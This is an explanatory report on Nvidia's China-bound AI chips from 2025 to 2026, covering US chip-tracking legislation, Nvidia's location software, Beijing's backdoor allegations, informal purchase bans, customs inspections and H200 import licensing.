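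The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted an exported chip. The mechanism need not be electronic. Rehman's critical blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), quotes a definition that accepts periodic audits at the buyer's site, and notes that the department would choose among the options. The strictest option would have the chip signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. None of these mechanisms would turn a chip off. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the proposal, says location software would confirm a chip's approximate region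 but not reveal what it was computing.

The programme would be small by government standards. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), put the spending Congress would have to approve at $12 million through 2031.

The bill's supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. An amendment dated 28 June, on file with the House Rules Committee (2026), would add it with the same one-year deadline. In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Banks's office, reported that sponsors of the Senate's defence bill would include it in their package of amendments. Cooper and Burke (2026) explain in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee. Rehman wrote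 on 18 November that negotiations were continuing and that the final text should appear in December. The Chip Security Act was still a proposal sixteen months after the CAC cited it.

Even if enacted, the original bill would probably not have covered the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay under the performance thresholds where the bill's controlled classes start. The requirement also applies only to exports after the deadline, so it would not reach chips already running in Chinese data centres. The H200, however, is far above the thresholds, so a later shipment to an approved Chinese buyer could arrive with a location mechanism required by American law.

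In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said the opposite in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes him as saying their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for comment. Foster's account is believable, since by then Nvidia had a product that did something very similar.

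### Nvidia's own location software

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported on 9 December 2025, citing people familiar with the product, that Nvidia had built an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. The update would rely on the chips' confidential-computing functions, the same family of functions that provides attestation. Nvidia had been demonstrating it privately for some months.

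In its announcement that month, Nvidia described the software as a way for data-centre operators to monitor their equipment. It said that customers would install the software themselves, that the code would be open for inspection, and that the software could read data from a chip but not change how the chip worked. The company added that its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". Because this denial specified "hardware" tracking, it did not rule out tracking by software, which Nvidia was then developing.

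Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026, almost ten months after the summons, under the name Fleet Intelligence, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). It can monitor Hopper chips, including their temperature, but Nvidia offers attestation, the signed proof of identity that a secure location check depends on, only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. This limit is probably in the service rather than the hardware, because researchers had already run a location test on the H100, a Hopper chip.

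The software supports one part of the CAC's statement, since tracking technology was further along in the summer of 2025 than Nvidia's public denials suggested. If Nvidia was demonstrating the software in the autumn, its engineers had probably begun work on it by the time of the summons. The software does not support the rest of the charge. It is not a hidden function in the H20, because customers choose to install it and it runs on other chips, and it cannot shut a chip down because it can only read data.

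On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its previously optional Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States so that they could prove the identity and location of their chips in US government audits. The service already covered more than 100,000 chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came the day before Jensen Huang was due to face Congress over chips that had reached China.

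### The best case for Beijing's worry

The strongest version of the Chinese concern is that Washington could order Nvidia to add a new function to the H20 through a firmware update, even if the chip had no backdoor in July 2025. Only Nvidia can sign the chip's firmware, and Nvidia has to obey American law. No promise it made in 2025 could bind a future Congress. Owners install updates because they fix faults and because new software often requires them. An owner who regretted an update might not be able to undo it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* notes that the H100 appears to have rollback protection, which stops anyone from reinstalling older firmware. This is a normal defence against hackers, who exploit known flaws in older versions.

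American officials had given Beijing reasons to think this way. A week before the summons, the White House published an AI Action Plan that proposed using "new and existing location verification features" to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern (quoted in Geopolitechs). Chinese officials could fairly ask which features already existed. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch diversion to China. The devices were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers (Crouse, 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*). Nvidia said that it did not install tracking devices in its products (Wccftech, 2025, *The U.S. Is Reportedly Adding Location Tracking Mechanisms to AI Server Shipments*). The report does not implicate the H20, since the trackers were separate from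 the chips, but it shows that the US government was willing to track AI hardware without telling the buyer.

Several factors reduce the risk of a remote shutdown but do not eliminate it. Well-run clusters do not install updates automatically. An operator the size of Alibaba can test new firmware on a few machines first, or refuse it and go without security fixes. Outside commands cannot reach chips on an isolated network. A shutdown order would also hurt Nvidia badly, because every foreign customer would learn that the same could happen to them. That harm would deter Nvidia more than it would deter a government in a military crisis, which is presumably the case Chinese planners care about.

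The argument also applies to far more than the H20, including the Intel and AMD processors in many of the same servers and almost any foreign device that takes signed updates. It is a sensible reason to keep American chips out of weapons systems and government networks. But for a company using H20s to run a shopping assistant, the likelier danger was that Washington would stop new deliveries, as it had in April 2025.

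### What test would settle the charge

If the H20 had a working backdoor, proving it would be fairly easy. A laboratory could buy H20s from ordinary stock, run them in a server while recording all the server's network traffic, and show a chip sending out its location unprompted or stopping on an outsider's command. It could then publish the method so that other laboratories could repeat the test.

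Showing that an H20 has no hidden tracker or kill switch is harder, because a function that waits for a secret signal might stay inactive throughout testing. Nvidia would have to give its firmware source code to a laboratory that both governments trusted. The laboratory would build the firmware from that code and confirm that it matched the version on chips already sold. Reviewers could then search the code for any routine that contacts an outside server, checks for a licence or accepts commands from someone other than the owner. To look for hidden circuits, they would compare sample chips with Nvidia's design files under a microscope, which is slow and expensive for a processor with tens of billions of transistors. They would have to repeat the firmware review for every update.

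Even a clean result would not resolve the worry about future firmware. One remedy would be to make the chip accept new code only if both Nvidia and the customer had signed it.

Both sides could have started on the simpler tests in 2025. Nvidia's post listed "independent validation" as part of good security, and Chinese laboratories had plenty of chips to examine. A security agency might keep a real discovery secret, so the CAC's silence does not prove that the H20 could not be tracked or shut off remotely. But the CAC had already made the accusation in public, and a repeatable test would have greatly strengthened it.

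## How companies were told to stop buying

While the CAC was questioning Nvidia in public, Chinese officials were pressing its customers in private. They began with questions and notices about the H20 in the summer of 2025 and ordered large firms off the RTX Pro 6000D in September. By November they were telling some data centres to take foreign chips out of their racks. The agencies published none of these instructions. Almost everything known about them comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and those people did not always agree. They described the following steps:

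| When (2025) | Agency | Who received it | Chips | Instruction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | CAC, MIIT and others | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, smaller firms | H20 | Explain why you need it; avoid it, above all for government work | Unnamed people, three news organisations |
| July and August | CAC | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent | H20, or Nvidia chips generally | Suspend new orders | Unnamed people, two news organisations; a third heard otherwise |
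| By late August | NDRC | Technology firms | All Nvidia chips | Do not buy | Unnamed people, one news organisation |
| Mid-September | CAC | ByteDance, Alibaba and others | RTX Pro 6000D | End testing and cancel orders | Unnamed people, two news organisations |
| By early November | Not identified | New data centres with state funding | All foreign AI chips | Use only domestic chips | Two unnamed people, one news organisation |

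### Questions and notices about the H20

Regulators were already steering AI firms away from the H20 in September 2024, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar* (Meyer, 2024). Firms still bought billions of dollars' worth in early 2025, so the guidance did little to restrain them, at least while they expected Washington to cut off supply.

Some of the notices that Bloomberg Government reported on 12 August 2025 resembled questionnaires. According to the full text of the article, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), officials asked why a firm bought H20s when it could buy Chinese chips, whether it had to, and whether it had found any security problems in Nvidia's hardware. The last question suggests that the authorities were still looking for evidence of the flaws they had asked Nvidia to explain.

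More than half a dozen people familiar with the policy discussions told Bloomberg that the letters did not ban the H20 outright. The strictest guidance applied to sensitive work, much as Beijing had already kept Tesla cars and iPhones out of certain institutions. One person said officials had begun to discuss extending that guidance to other settings.

The CAC and other agencies also met with Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and some smaller firms and asked them to explain their H20 purchases, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, a Reuters report from the same day. One source said officials worried that material Nvidia had requested from Chinese customers for US government review might contain client data. This concern was more concrete than the one about a hidden shutdown function, because the firms could show officials what Nvidia had requested.

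Wu and Olcott (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *China tells Alibaba, ByteDance to justify purchases of Nvidia AI chips* that MIIT was asking the two companies similar questions. Two of their three sources said some firms planned to order fewer chips as a result. A data-centre operator told them that buying the H20 was not banned but had become "a politically incorrect thing to do".

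The Information, an American technology news site, cited three sources who said the CAC had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend their purchases of Nvidia chips. Reuters's sources said companies had received no order to stop. Both reports mentioned ByteDance and Tencent, so a difference in the firms covered cannot fully explain the disagreement.

Later in August the Financial Times published an account closer to The Information's. According to the summary in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, the CAC had told the biggest firms to place no new H20 orders until the government finished a national security review. The NDRC had separately asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chip. The CAC never announced such a review. The accounts may disagree because officials asked firms to hold off for the time being, which some managers could have taken as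 an order and others as temporary advice.

The date of the CAC's instruction is also uncertain. Notebookcheck's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*, another summary of the Financial Times article, puts it within a week of 15 July, when the US commerce secretary angered senior Chinese officials with a remark on television. In that case the instruction would have come before the CAC summoned Nvidia on 31 July. The Information's report points to a date no earlier than the last days of July.

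### The order against the RTX Pro 6000D

In mid-September the CAC went from asking to ordering. *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, Financial Times, 17 September 2025) reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies that week to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D and stop testing it. Some firms had signalled orders in the tens of thousands and were already trying out the card with Nvidia's server suppliers. After the CAC's instruction, they told those suppliers to stop.

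Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) gave the same account that evening, citing its own unnamed sources. The two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, but the evidence for the order is stronger than for the reported August halt on H20 purchases, because no other outlet's sources contradicted the order.

The instruction to cancel orders was clear. An executive at one of the companies told Wu and colleagues that people had earlier hoped for new supplies from Nvidia if the political situation improved, but everyone was now working on the domestic system. By then, regulators had concluded that Chinese chips performed about as well as the chips Nvidia could sell in China.

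Reuters' *China tells tech firms to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, FT reports* repeated the agency's finding from earlier that week that demand for the card was lukewarm and that some major firms had decided not to order it. This is consistent with orders for tens of thousands of cards, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of additional H20s that Nvidia had hoped to sell. The card was also much slower than the H20 at generating text, so the CAC's firmest order applied to the chip that Chinese companies needed less.

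### Whether the order covered every Nvidia chip

The Financial Times first wrote on 17 September that the CAC had told companies to stop buying all of Nvidia's AI chips. Reuters repeated this wording in *China tells tech firms to stop buying all of Nvidia's AI chips*, where it remains. The Financial Times then removed the word "all", and at 12:28 UTC Bloomberg corrected its summary, *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025), to match. Less than half an hour later, Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025) described an order about the RTX Pro 6000D alone.

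Even the amended Financial Times article was ambiguous about which chips the ban covered. It opened by reporting a ban on buying "Nvidia's artificial intelligence chips" but gave details for only one card. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) reported the ban as covering Nvidia's AI chips in general, including the new card. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, mentioned only the card.

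The broad version reappeared in October, when the Financial Times wrote that regulators led by the CAC had told firms in mid-September to end orders and testing "for all Nvidia products". But the article also described the guidance as discouraging purchases of Nvidia's China-specific chips, naming the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, and did not explain the difference. The newspaper may have combined the CAC's order with the NDRC's wider request from August, or learned more since September.

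There is good evidence for the order against the RTX Pro 6000D, but not for a formal CAC ban on all Nvidia products. The two would have had much the same effect on a large firm ordering AI chips that autumn, because American law already kept Nvidia's strongest chips out of China and officials had discouraged buying the H20 since the summer. Wu and colleagues described the RTX Pro 6000D as the last product Nvidia could sell there in significant volumes.

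The scope of the September order mattered more for gaming cards and for chips that Washington might allow later. Chinese officials gave separate instructions about the H200 in January 2026 and about a gaming card that May, which suggests they did not think the order covered everything. This evidence is weak, because they might have issued new instructions for a new product anyway.

### State-funded data centres

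In early November, Reuters reported that the government had issued guidance on state-funded data centres, rather than on particular companies. According to its article, carried by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Owners of projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

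This went further than the September order because it covered AMD and Intel as well as Nvidia, and applied to chips that firms had already bought and installed. It also affected private companies. One of Reuters' two sources described a private technology company that had accepted state money and planned to equip a facility in a northwestern province with Nvidia chips. The project stopped before construction began.

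The guidance could have affected many projects. A Reuters review of government tenders found that AI data-centre projects had drawn more than $100 billion in state funding since 2021, and that most Chinese data centres had received some. The evidence supports a restriction on at least some projects, but the sources did not name the agency behind the guidance or know whether it applied nationwide or only in certain provinces.

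Later that month, Reuters' *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips* cited a report in The Information that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres. The Information attributed this to two ByteDance employees and said the company had bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese firm. The article does not say whether those data centres had state funding. If they had none, ByteDance faced a stricter standard than the one Reuters had described.

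### How informal guidance works

Notebookcheck calls the CAC's instruction on the H20 "window guidance". The term comes from central banking, where officials privately tell commercial banks how much to lend. In the Nvidia case, an agency called managers to a meeting or sent them a notice, and often asked them to justify a purchase that was still legal. The managers then had to decide whether to buy the chips and risk a dispute with the agency.

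ByteDance and Tencent need the goodwill of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) for most of their business. Engadget reported that companies could face substantial CAC fines if they disobeyed. The regulator need not make explicit threats, because a company with hundreds of millions of users knows that the CAC might investigate it over other matters.

Asking companies for their reasons can reduce orders even if officials never set a limit, because a firm that doesn't know how many H20s will attract attention has good reason to order fewer than it wants. A company that explains why it cannot use a Chinese chip also gives the government useful information about what that chip lacks.

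The method is fast. The CAC's formal review of Micron took seven weeks, but in September 2025 the regulator got firms to halt work on the RTX Pro 6000D within days. The instruction is also easy to deny, because a company or foreign government challenging it has no published text to cite.

Officials can reverse these instructions just as easily, because there is no published ban to repeal. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they would be able to buy a limited number of H200s. That September, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026), MIIT asked ByteDance and Alibaba to report their plans to buy another Nvidia chip, the RTX PRO 5500 for professional computers, and told some companies that the government intended to approve the purchases.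 In August 2025, MIIT had questioned the same two firms about their H20 orders, and some buyers had then cut their orders.

The disadvantage of merely discouraging purchases is that firms comply unevenly. The Express Tribune (2025) cites a Reuters report from early September 2025 that major technology firms still wanted more Nvidia chips. This doesn't mean they bought them, but the government evidently did not rely on persuasion alone, because customs teams were soon checking shipments to make sure that firms had stopped ordering.

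In January 2026 officials told companies to buy the H200 only when "necessary". The Decoder's *China reportedly limits Nvidia H200 purchases to special cases* (2026) describes the directive as deliberately vague. University research laboratories were one example of an acceptable buyer. According to The Standard, one person told Reuters that the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", but that this might change. RTÉ reported the same month that Beijing had asked some firms to halt their H200 orders while it considered whether to allow access and on what conditions. Companies cannot easily design data centres while access to the chips is this uncertain. The Decoder also mentions a report that some Chinese server makers had already placed non-refundable orders. Nvidia disputed this, saying that it did not take payment for undelivered orders.

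Some of this uncertainty may suit the government. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, told Bloomberg in August 2025 that Beijing appeared to be using "regulatory uncertainty to create a captive market" large enough to absorb Huawei's supply, while still letting firms buy the H20s they needed. To get the same result with a published quota, officials would have to predict how many chips Huawei could deliver and revise the quota whenever they were wrong.

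### Discouragement, purchase bans and import bans

News reports used the word "ban" for measures of quite different strength:

- Under discouragement, a firm may still buy the chip but can expect to answer for it. The August 2025 notices about the H20 are an example, at least as Bloomberg's sources described them.
- A purchase ban tells particular buyers not to order. The CAC did this with the RTX Pro 6000D in September 2025. An order of this kind does not by itself stop other companies from buying the card, or make it illegal to bring into the country.
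- An import ban stops the product at the border, whoever ordered it. In May 2026 China added the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia had cut down to meet US export rules, to a customs list of banned goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*.

An import ban tends to leave better evidence than a private instruction, because customs officers need to know what to stop. The Financial Times cited a document and two people for the ban on the RTX 5090D V2. AI developers had been using the card, but Nvidia had designed it for gamers and 3D artists, and a private instruction to ByteDance would not have affected those buyers.

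The rule on state-funded data centres restricts where a company may use a chip, so it could in principle still buy the chip for a data centre without state funding. Global Trade Alert, which tracks government measures affecting trade, has separate entries for the August discouragement, the September purchase ban, the data-centre rule and the 2026 import restriction, and uses the word "reportedly" in each.

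### What Nvidia and the foreign ministry said

Nvidia responded to the August reports by playing down government sales, the market Beijing cared about most. In a statement on 12 August, it said the H20 was "not a military product or for government infrastructure" and that China had never relied on American chips for government operations. Nvidia was giving up government sales in the hope of keeping its commercial customers.

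Speaking in London on 17 September, Jensen Huang did not dispute the report about the RTX Pro 6000D. He said he was disappointed but patient, because China and the United States had "larger agendas to work out". In November, after the report about ByteDance, an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that "the regulatory landscape" kept the company from offering a competitive data-centre chip in China, without specifying whose regulations. In September 2026 a spokesperson blamed both outdated American export controls and "China's own limits on US imports".

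China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the instructions. When Reuters asked about the H20 guidance, spokesperson Lin Jian replied, "I am not familiar with what you mentioned", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks on August 13, 2025* (2025). An open ban on an American product would have been awkward that week. China and the United States had just extended their tariff truce by 90 days, as a reporter noted in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks on August 12, 2025* (2025), and Lin was urging Washington to keep chip supply chains stable.

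On September 18 the news agency AFP asked Lin to confirm the Financial Times report. According to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on September 18, 2025* (2025), he referred the reporter to the "competent authorities" and said China opposed discriminatory measures against certain countries on trade and technology. The obvious authority was the CAC, which had not answered the Financial Times or Reuters the day before.

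## Port inspections and import approval

In the autumn of 2025, customs officers began searching shipments for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. The searches put small importers under the same control as the large firms that the CAC had instructed. In 2026, the government rationed imports of the much more powerful H200.

### The October 2025 inspections

On 10 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese customs had sent teams of officers to major ports over the previous few weeks to carry out strict checks on chip shipments. Three people with knowledge of the inspections said the original aim was to make sure Chinese companies had stopped ordering the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Customs coordinated with the CAC, which had told the companies to stop. One of the three said officers had since begun checking all advanced chips, partly to catch smuggled ones.

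Before the inspections, importers had little to fear at the border as long as they paid the duty. Customs does not appear to have published a new rule when the inspections began, and the Financial Times did not explain on what grounds an officer could turn back an H20 whose papers were in order. Officers may not have needed grounds, because a strict inspection takes time, and a buyer who already knew that the CAC disapproved of the purchase would have had good reason to give up.

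The evidence for the inspections comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard, and neither customs nor Nvidia would discuss it. The wider check on all advanced chips is the least certain part of the report, since only one person described it. But customs blocked a third Nvidia chip three months later, which makes the October account easier to believe.

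### Past declarations and Tower Research

Two of the Financial Times's sources said some customs officials also looked into whether companies had made false declarations about chips they had already imported. This gave customs a stronger legal basis, because a false declaration is an offence whatever the goods are. A firm could also face questions about hardware it had been running for months, for example if a broker had declared AI servers as ordinary computers.

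The only company publicly linked to the inspections was Tower Research Capital, a high-frequency trading firm based in New York. Customs was investigating whether it had smuggled about $17 million of hardware into China, by checking whether the equipment matched what the firm had declared. Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling* describes the equipment as customised processors and networking gear for use at the Shanghai Futures Exchange. The Financial Times called the investigation part of the new wave of import controls. Trading firms buy such hardware to place orders faster than their rivals, so the case suggests that customs was interested in advanced computing equipment generally, not only in chips for AI models.

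### Chinese officers and American export controls

Under the wider checks, a Chinese officer who stopped every advanced chip at the port would be doing what American officials wanted. The Financial Times counted at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's top AI chips smuggled into China and sold there in the three months from May 2025, more than a fifth of what Nvidia had earned from the H20 in its last weeks of sales before the American ban. US law barred the smuggled chips from China, but Beijing had long objected to that law and had no obligation to enforce it.

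Officers had a practical reason to check for both legal and smuggled chips. Stopping only the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D would have removed the weaker, legal products and left the stronger, smuggled ones on sale. Companies determined to keep using Nvidia's software would then have had more reason to buy from smugglers.

American investigators were also targeting the trade, and in an operation called Gatekeeper they seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, and two other businessmen were in custody. The seizures were large for a criminal case but equaled only about 5% of the trade the Financial Times had counted in a single quarter.

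Chinese customs does not appear to have published figures for its own seizures, but prices give some indication of what happened. One person told Reuters that at the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (over $800,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Eight of the chips would have cost about $216,000 at the price reported for legal orders. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American law still barred, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

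Such prices suggest that legal supply fell far short of demand. They don't show how much of the increase came from stricter policing, because Chinese firms also wanted far more computing power in 2026 than in 2025. Some chips were clearly still getting through, since servers were still on sale. Three people told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

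### The January 2026 block on the H200

After Trump opened H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, Chinese firms ordered more than two million of the chips at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total, although Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock. These figures come from Reuters' sources in The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. The Financial Times's sources said Nvidia expected orders for more than a million. Nvidia's suppliers were working around the clock for deliveries as early as March.

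Beijing began to slow imports of Nvidia's H200 before the US government formally approved the exports on 13 January. On 8 January, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) relayed the first reports that officials had asked companies to wait. In the week of the approval, Chinese customs told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country, according to three people who spoke to Reuters.

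These agents were presumably the brokers who file import papers for other companies. If so, customs could block the chip without inspecting any shipments, because brokers would not file declarations they knew customs would reject.

Officials gave no reason for the order and did not say whether it was permanent. Reuters could not establish whether it applied to chips that firms had already ordered. Within days, makers of H200 components such as printed circuit boards had paused production, according to Report.az's *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article.

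In 2025, port checks came weeks or months after the private guidance. This time, officials instructed buyers and customs agents in the same week, before any licensed H200 could have arrived.

### Approvals without deliveries

Two weeks later Beijing appeared to reverse its position. TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026), a Reuters story from 28 January, reported that the government had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The approval came while Jensen Huang was visiting China, and other companies were queuing for later batches.

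The approval came with conditions. Beijing had discussed making companies buy a quota of domestic chips before they could import foreign ones. Parameter's *China Clears H200 Chip Imports for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent*, a second-hand account of Reuters' reporting, adds that one source called the conditions too restrictive. Asia Times described the official line in late January more mildly, saying companies could buy the H200 but should consider local chips first.

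Almost no chips were delivered for months, partly because Washington did not grant its first licences for named customers until February. By early March, US officials said Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese customers. Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026), citing the Financial Times, noted that the company had meanwhile stopped making the chips for China. Nvidia moved the capacity it had reserved at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin. It later restarted H200 production after receiving more American licences and new Chinese orders.

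By May the main obstacle was in Beijing. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said China's central government had not let its companies buy the chips. According to The Straits Times, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said the company did not know whether China would allow any imports. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export licensing, told a House committee that Nvidia had shipped "very few" H200s to the mainland and Hong Kong. He called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

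The 400,000 purchases approved in January had produced very little by mid-July. Reuters' sources may have mistaken a provisional decision for a final one, or the conditions may have been too strict for buyers to meet. Either way, approval to buy an H200 evidently did not amount to permission to import it.

### How a purchase worked in the summer of 2026

The Information reported that the limited H200 purchases officials promised leading AI companies in July might total fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half the number approved in January. The chips were for training AI models. For inference, officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first.

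That division matched the way Chinese companies already worked. They increasingly ran finished models on domestic chips, but most still trained them on Nvidia's (Goel, 2026, *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*). The division also reserved running finished models, the work the H20 had done best, for Chinese chipmakers. Enforcing it would be difficult because the same H200 can both train models and serve users, and a regulator at the port cannot tell how it will be used.

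By August a legal purchase had to pass through roughly these steps:

1. The US Commerce Department licenses the sale to a named buyer, which must have adequate security procedures and must not use the chips for military purposes.
2. The buyer tells Chinese officials how many chips it needs and why.
3. The NDRC approves or rejects the purchase. A company needs separate approval each time, even if it orders a complete server from a supplier such as Lenovo.
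4. Nvidia sends the chips through the United States for the required testing, and pays the 25% tariff there.
5. Chinese customs admits the shipment, or the buyer takes delivery in Hong Kong.

The American steps follow published rules, but accounts of the Chinese steps come from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Beijing has not published its criteria or said how long a decision takes. A company could therefore hold an American licence for tens of thousands of chips without knowing whether or when it could install them.

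The first sizeable deliveries came that summer, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to the Financial Times report summarised by The Standard (2026). The report said a few other companies expected similar shipments soon. Lenovo and other Nvidia partners began telling Chinese customers that they could order H200 products again if the NDRC approved.

Reports differed on where these chips had gone. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* stressed that regulators were sending hardware to Hong Kong, but the Financial Times had reported that the batches entered the mainland. In November, three people told Reuters that China had let in some H200s, and one of them said that several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

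### Other Nvidia cards at the border

Officials could consider each H200 purchase separately because the chip was so expensive and sought-after that they would notice any large order. But they banned the RTX 5090D V2 gaming card outright at the border. Global Trade Alert dates the announcement of that restriction to 20 May 2026.

Beijing seemed readier to admit the RTX Pro 5500 than the H200, which it was holding back. The RTX Pro 5500 is a less powerful professional card that could still run AI models and met American export limits. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of them, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is about $12,000 a card, less than half the price of an H200. MIIT had told some companies in September that it meant to approve these purchases.

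### What Washington licensed and what Beijing let in

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in US export law to publish licensing data that the government normally keeps confidential. The data make it possible to compare the US and Chinese governments' decisions. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact total as 879,868, which includes Nvidia's chips and AMD's MI325X, a competitor to Nvidia's H200.

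EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down the largest approvals by buyer. The table shows them alongside the deliveries to the mainland that the Financial Times and Reuters reported.

| Buyer | Chips licensed by Washington, as of 11 May 2026 | Reported deliveries to the mainland |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and a subsidiary | 75,000 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD | about 10,000 H200s by August |
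| Tencent and a subsidiary | 75,000 Nvidia, 75,000 AMD | about 10,000 H200s by August |
| Alibaba | 75,000 Nvidia | not reported by name |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 | not reported by name |
| DiDi | 75,000 AMD | not reported by name |
| Baidu | 43,000 Nvidia | not reported by name |
| BYD | 4,000 | not reported by name |
| All buyers | 879,868 | no total published; "several" firms with about 10,000 H200s each by November |

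Washington approved about a quarter of the chips the companies had asked for, and Beijing then admitted a much smaller share of those. Even if ten Chinese companies had each received 10,000 H200s by November, which is more than Reuters' "several" implies, the total would have been about 11% of the number licensed by May. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 13% of their Nvidia allowance by August.

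The tables in the American records date from 11 May and mark the chips as "approved, not shipped", so they are a good count of approvals but do not show what crossed the border afterwards. The Financial Times wrote in August that the United States had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, while other outlets gave a limit of 75,000. The largest Nvidia approvals in the tables are for exactly 75,000, which fits the lower figure. Washington may have raised the limit after May, but nobody has reported a decision to do so.

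The records also renewed concerns about smuggling. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast described as suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had found that they had empty offices and links to companies under national security sanctions. Neither firm responded to CNBC's request for comment. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD had rated the risk of the chips being diverted as "low" on every application. Nvidia defended the licensing process as long and strict. The Next Web reported that in July Nvidia had cut more than half of its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers.

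### Why the chips went to Hong Kong

Hong Kong is part of China but lies outside the mainland's customs border, so a company can take delivery of an H200 there without clearing mainland customs. In August, Chinese regulators told buyers that they could ship their chips to Hong Kong and use them there. The regulators wanted the companies to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers.

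The arrangement makes sense because engineers do not need to be near the chips they use. A team in Beijing can send its training data and code to a data centre in Hong Kong, start a training run remotely and copy back the finished model. The company can use H200s this way, while its mainland data centres still need other chips, which officials would like to be Chinese.

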